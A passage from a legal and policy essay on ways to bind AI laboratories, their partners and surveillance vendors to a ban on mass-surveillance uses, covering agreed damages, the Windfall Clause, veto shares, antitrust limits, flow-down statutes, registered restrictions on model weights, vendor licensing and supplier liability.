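Breaches would be harder to detect than in Bangladesh. An engineer can see a cracked column, but a surveillance system runs on private servers and processes confidential data. The contract would have to let an auditor see the customer's client list and samples of its logs, and someone would have to pay the auditor. The clothing companies each paid up to $500,000 a year towards the Bangladesh programme, which is more than a small AI laboratory could easily spend on checking its customers.

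Some would object that an unelected laboratory and an unelected campaign group would be deciding what police forces may do. As in the Pentagon dispute, the objection is strongest when the buyer has no alternative, which could happen if every leading developer appointed the same group. The contracts could limit this power by letting the group bring claims but having independent arbitrators interpret the definition.

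### What a breach should cost

Neither the laboratory nor the human rights group would lose money if a customer tracked strangers, so ordinary damages might come to almost nothing. The parties can instead agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. In 1914 the House of Lords enforced an agreement of this kind against a dealer called New Garage, which had promised Dunlop directly that it would pay £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Dunlop lost a similar case against Selfridge the next year because the two had no contract.

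Courts refuse to enforce agreed sums that they consider penalties. English judges ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, even though the parking company had not shown any loss. American courts usually require the sum to be a reasonable forecast of the claimant's loss. A laboratory could point to the cost of an investigation, lost customers and damage to its reputation, but a court might still refuse to enforce a very large sum.

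An agreed payment for each forbidden sale may not deter the laboratory's partner if surveillance is profitable. Suppose the partner has agreed to pay $5 million per forbidden sale and expects to earn $40 million from a sale to a surveillance vendor. It could break the ban, pay and keep $35 million. A clause requiring the partner to hand over everything it earned from the sale would be a stronger deterrent, but an American court might refuse to enforce it as a penalty because the amount depends on the partner's gain. The laboratory should therefore also seek the right to a court order stopping the sale, though a judge could decline to grant one.

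A partner that breaches the contract could also lose its licence. For several years, only OpenAI could trigger its AGI clause, and it had strong commercial reasons not to. A contract could avoid this weakness by returning the partner's rights to the laboratory automatically once an arbitrator finds a breach, even if the laboratory wants to keep the customer. The partner would probably demand a lower price in return.

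### The Windfall Clause

A promise to pay a calculable amount avoids most arguments about what counts as a breach. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so great that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. It calls for a legal commitment because companies had published many ethical principles but few ways to make them binding. The money would help people who lost their jobs to automation, reduce inequality and make political upheaval less likely.

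The payment would work like an income tax, but its brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of the world's total output. In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
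| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away just under 10 per cent of its profit. Very large companies can already reach the lowest bracket that requires payment. Saudi Aramco, an oil producer, earned $161 billion in 2022, about 0.16 per cent of world output, and would have owed roughly $600 million.

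Signing early is cheap because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They estimate the present cost of that commitment at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They describe their discount rate as 10 per cent a year, but they probably used a rate nearer 11. At exactly 10 per cent, the cost is about $1.1 billion, which is still small compared with the profits at stake.

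The low expected cost also supports their legal argument, because American courts judge directors by what was reasonable when they made a decision. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. Nobody would call the grant improper just because it turned out to be so valuable. That argument protects the directors who sign the Clause. Later directors would have to pay because the company would owe a debt, provided that the Clause named someone entitled to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues left the question of who would distribute the money for later work.

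*The Windfall Clause* concedes that a tax might be better, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But a company can sign the Clause without waiting for a political majority, and its donations can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. The Clause could also excuse part of the payment if taxes took too much. Evasion is the more serious worry because a company might use creative accounting or move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed.

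A later paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), uses a mathematical model of competing developers to examine why they might join. If everyone has promised to donate part of a windfall, the winner keeps less, which should weaken the temptation to neglect safety in order to win. The effect depends partly on how much companies dislike seeing the money go to good causes.

OpenAI once had an arrangement comparable to a Windfall Clause. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares before any investor had reached them. A Windfall Clause would need to require an outside party's consent for any amendment. Otherwise, a company could renegotiate it just as the payments became likely.

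The Clause would not hinder the surveillance vendor, which could pay what it owed and continue. It also does not cover a partner's profits from the laboratory's work unless the partner signs too. A laboratory could make signing a condition of its licence, but a partner with other suppliers might refuse.

### A special share with a veto

A company can also give an outsider a special share whose only power is to block certain decisions. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave the Purpose Foundation shares that let it veto a sale of the company, so the owners can no longer decide to sell on their own.

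Anthropic gave a broader power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trustees can influence every decision through the directors they choose, but they cannot block a forbidden sale themselves.

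A veto would work better for the laboratory's pledge. The laboratory could forbid sales for mass surveillance in its certificate of incorporation and require the trust's consent to any exception or amendment. A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask a court to block an act that exceeds the company's powers under its certificate. If the customer is also a party to the case and the result would be fair, the court can set the contract aside, though it may order compensation. The customer could then lose its contract because of a restriction it never accepted, which could not happen under a charter that was only posted on a website.

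The veto should also cover transfers of the laboratory's technology, because the certificate passes to a buyer of the whole company but not to a buyer of only the model weights. The certificate also doesn't restrict a partner's sales unless it requires the laboratory to put the ban in every partner's contract. A trust concentrates power in a few people who are hard to remove, but this is less dangerous if the trust can only block surveillance sales than if it can run the company.

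### Developers acting together

If one laboratory refuses the vendor, another may accept it, so developers have a reason to adopt the same ban. Agreeing with one another to do so is risky under United States antitrust law. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Amodei had called for coordination on 12 September, and leaders at the other companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers object to rivals promising one another to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

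CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court accepted much the same argument in 1978. An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

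An agreement among developers to refuse surveillance customers would be easier to defend, because it would not raise prices or reduce competition for other customers' business. But it would still be a boycott, and in 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, although the designers claimed to be protecting themselves from piracy. It would be safer for an independent body to draft a ban and for each developer to decide separately whether to use it, since American law generally lets a company choose its own customers.

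The White House accord could run into the same difficulty, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety discussions. Congress could grant a broader exemption, but it might do better to enact the restriction itself, which would also cover developers that would never have agreed to it voluntarily.

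### Flow-down clauses required by law

California has already made some developers put a restriction in their licences. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires providers of popular generative AI systems to add hidden markings to the images, video and sound the systems produce. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the markings. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

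The Act provides a public enforcer, which an ordinary flow-down clause lacks. California's Attorney General and city or county lawyers can seek $5,000 from a provider for each violation, and each day counts separately. They can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its licence. Because the statute itself requires the licensee to stop, officials do not have to prove that the provider owned a copyright or suffered a loss. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start to August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well it works.

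A legislature could use the same design for surveillance. It would define the forbidden use, require developers to put the ban into their contracts, and require customers to pass it on. The attorney general could then sue a reseller that supplied a surveillance vendor without the clause, or a vendor that accepted the clause and ignored it.

The 96-hour rule applies only once the provider knows what the licensee has done, so a provider can reduce its obligations by not looking. A surveillance law should avoid this weakness by requiring reasonable checks, such as asking large customers what their products do and investigating credible complaints. The rule is also little practical help with downloaded weights, because the developer seldom learns what later users do.

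Congress may override state laws of this kind. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. One sponsor's office said it would apply to parts of the markings law. State rules on how people use AI would survive, so a ban that applies to the vendor would be safer from override than a rule about the laboratory's licences.

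### Restrictions that follow model weights

A broader statute could make a registered restriction bind everyone who later obtains a model, as a restriction on land can bind later owners. American legislatures have already extended the land rule. A landowner can give a charity or public body a "conservation easement", which might permanently forbid building on a wetland. Under a 1981 model law that many states have used, the charity can enforce the restriction without owning any land nearby, and the landowner can also give another charity the right to enforce it.

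For model weights, the developer would register the surveillance ban and attach the register's reference number to the file. In the earlier example, the start-up could no longer free the vendor from the ban by replacing the laboratory's licence with a permissive one. The ban would bind the vendor if it had notice of the register entry, which the statute could require hosting sites to display. An attorney general or an approved charity could ask a court to stop the forbidden use.

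Model pages often omit a model's origins. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list each model's ancestors and the models whose outputs helped train it. They also want standard usage policies and licences written specifically for open weights. The cards could serve some of the functions of a land register, although someone who modifies a model could dishonestly leave out an ancestor.

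The legal scholar Molly Van Houweling compared software licences with land restrictions in *The New Servitudes* (2008). She warned that restrictions can be costly for later users to discover, can remain in force after they stop being useful and can affect people who had no part in creating them. A register would make restrictions easier to find, and the statute could make each one expire after, say, ten years unless the developer renewed it. AI models become outdated quickly, so few restrictions would need to last longer.

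The harder objection is that the state would be enforcing rules that private companies wrote for strangers. Henderson and Lemley think legislators should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, rather than leave the matter to "private fiat". The Constitution may also limit such enforcement. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Conservation easements avoid much of this difficulty because the legislature lists the purposes they may serve. An AI statute could likewise accept restrictions only on listed uses, so that a laboratory could register a ban on mass surveillance but not one on competing with its products.

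Henderson and Lemley also worry that restrictive terms discourage honest research. A researcher who wants to know whether the laboratory's model can track people has to try tracking people with it. The statute should therefore exempt testing that does not expose people's data or put a surveillance system into use. In a 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, mentioned another option, in which a government agency would review and approve a model's licence before release. Officials could reject a badly drafted ban before it affected anyone, but they could also delay harmless models, which would hurt small laboratories most.

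No version of this statute would help if the vendor built its own model from a published paper.

### Licences for surveillance vendors

A licensing law could apply to the vendor regardless of what it used to build its system. In a 2024 article on licensing high-risk AI, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose treating some systems as unlawful until their makers show that they are safe, fair and legitimate. They argue that without licensing, regulators act only after harm has occurred, and that victims seldom have the information they need to prove a case.

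Under such a law, the vendor would owe its duty to the state. It would breach that duty by selling without a licence or outside the licence's terms, and the regulator could fine it or close the business. A police force could check a public list of licensed vendors before buying. If another company bought the vendor, the new owner would have to apply again. The law would not need to mention the laboratory's charter, but the laboratory could use the official list to refuse to supply anyone without a licence.

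The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, takes a different approach and would place most of its duties on developers. Saxena reports that companies which only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements. The bill would license the inspectors instead. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this system, says private organisations would compete to verify developers' safety measures, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

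The sponsors want to concentrate on the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Scott Franklin, as saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". This focus makes sense for catastrophic risks, which are likely to come from the most powerful models, but it is poorly suited to surveillance, because a small vendor with an ordinary model can track a whole city.

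Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat". *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of approved inspectors could amount to a ban. It acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would limit ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers to companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The bill would also require annual studies of whether there are enough verifiers.

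CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports a bill requiring outside reviews. A large company can afford such reviews more easily than a new rival can, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the bill would benefit the public, though it does not show that the bill is bad.

This problem is more serious with licences for surveillance vendors, because the government would be deciding who may supply its own police and might approve only vendors that did what the police wanted. It would help to have an independent regulator, require it to publish its reasons, and let outsiders challenge a licence in court. The burden on new entrants matters less here, since few of the people being tracked would mind having fewer surveillance firms.

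### Liability for suppliers

The last option is to make the laboratory liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows is breaking the ban. American trademark law has a similar rule. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying a product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is using it to infringe a trademark. The manufacturer does not have to take part in the infringement.

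Outside that area, courts often require more than knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies because Islamic State had used their platforms. The Court held that offering everyone the same services and failing to remove the group did not amount to aiding the attack. The laboratory could make a similar defence if the vendor were one of a million customers. The defence would be weaker if the laboratory had received proof of the surveillance and then helped the vendor improve its system.

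A statute could give a laboratory a short period to investigate after it receives credible evidence that a vendor has breached the laboratory's usage policy. If the laboratory found a breach and kept supplying the vendor, people whom the vendor had tracked could sue the laboratory for a fixed sum each, without having to prove financial loss. This would give the laboratory a reason to enforce its policy even against a valuable customer. It would also give the vendor's competitors a reason to make false accusations, so the statute should penalise those and let the vendor respond before losing its account.

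A law that punishes only suppliers who know about an offense encourages them to stay ignorant, which is why the *Inwood* phrase "reason to know" matters. But if legislators went much further and made developers liable for whatever strangers did with released weights, few developers would release any, and researchers and small companies would depend more on the largest laboratories. Liability for continuing to supply a known offender avoids most of that harm, because a developer that has already published its weights is no longer supplying anyone in particular.

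In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A court could then more easily order a developer to cut off the vendor's hosted access. A developer cannot easily shut down a model whose weights anyone can copy, so applying the requirement to such models could amount to a ban on releasing their weights.

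The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would divide liability between developers and deployers. It would treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer substantially altered an AI product or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. A developer's written ban could then help show what use it had intended, and a deployer that ignored the ban would bear the liability for doing so. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

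An agent who can accept a lawsuit on a vendor's behalf doesn't ensure that anyone can collect a judgment. A vendor with no American assets could ignore the court, and it could obtain its model from a developer in a country with looser rules. Legislators can still control what their own public bodies buy. A state could forbid its police from paying any unlicensed vendor, wherever the vendor was based, and could require the same of local forces that receive state money. An unlicensed vendor would lose those customers, though it might keep its foreign ones.
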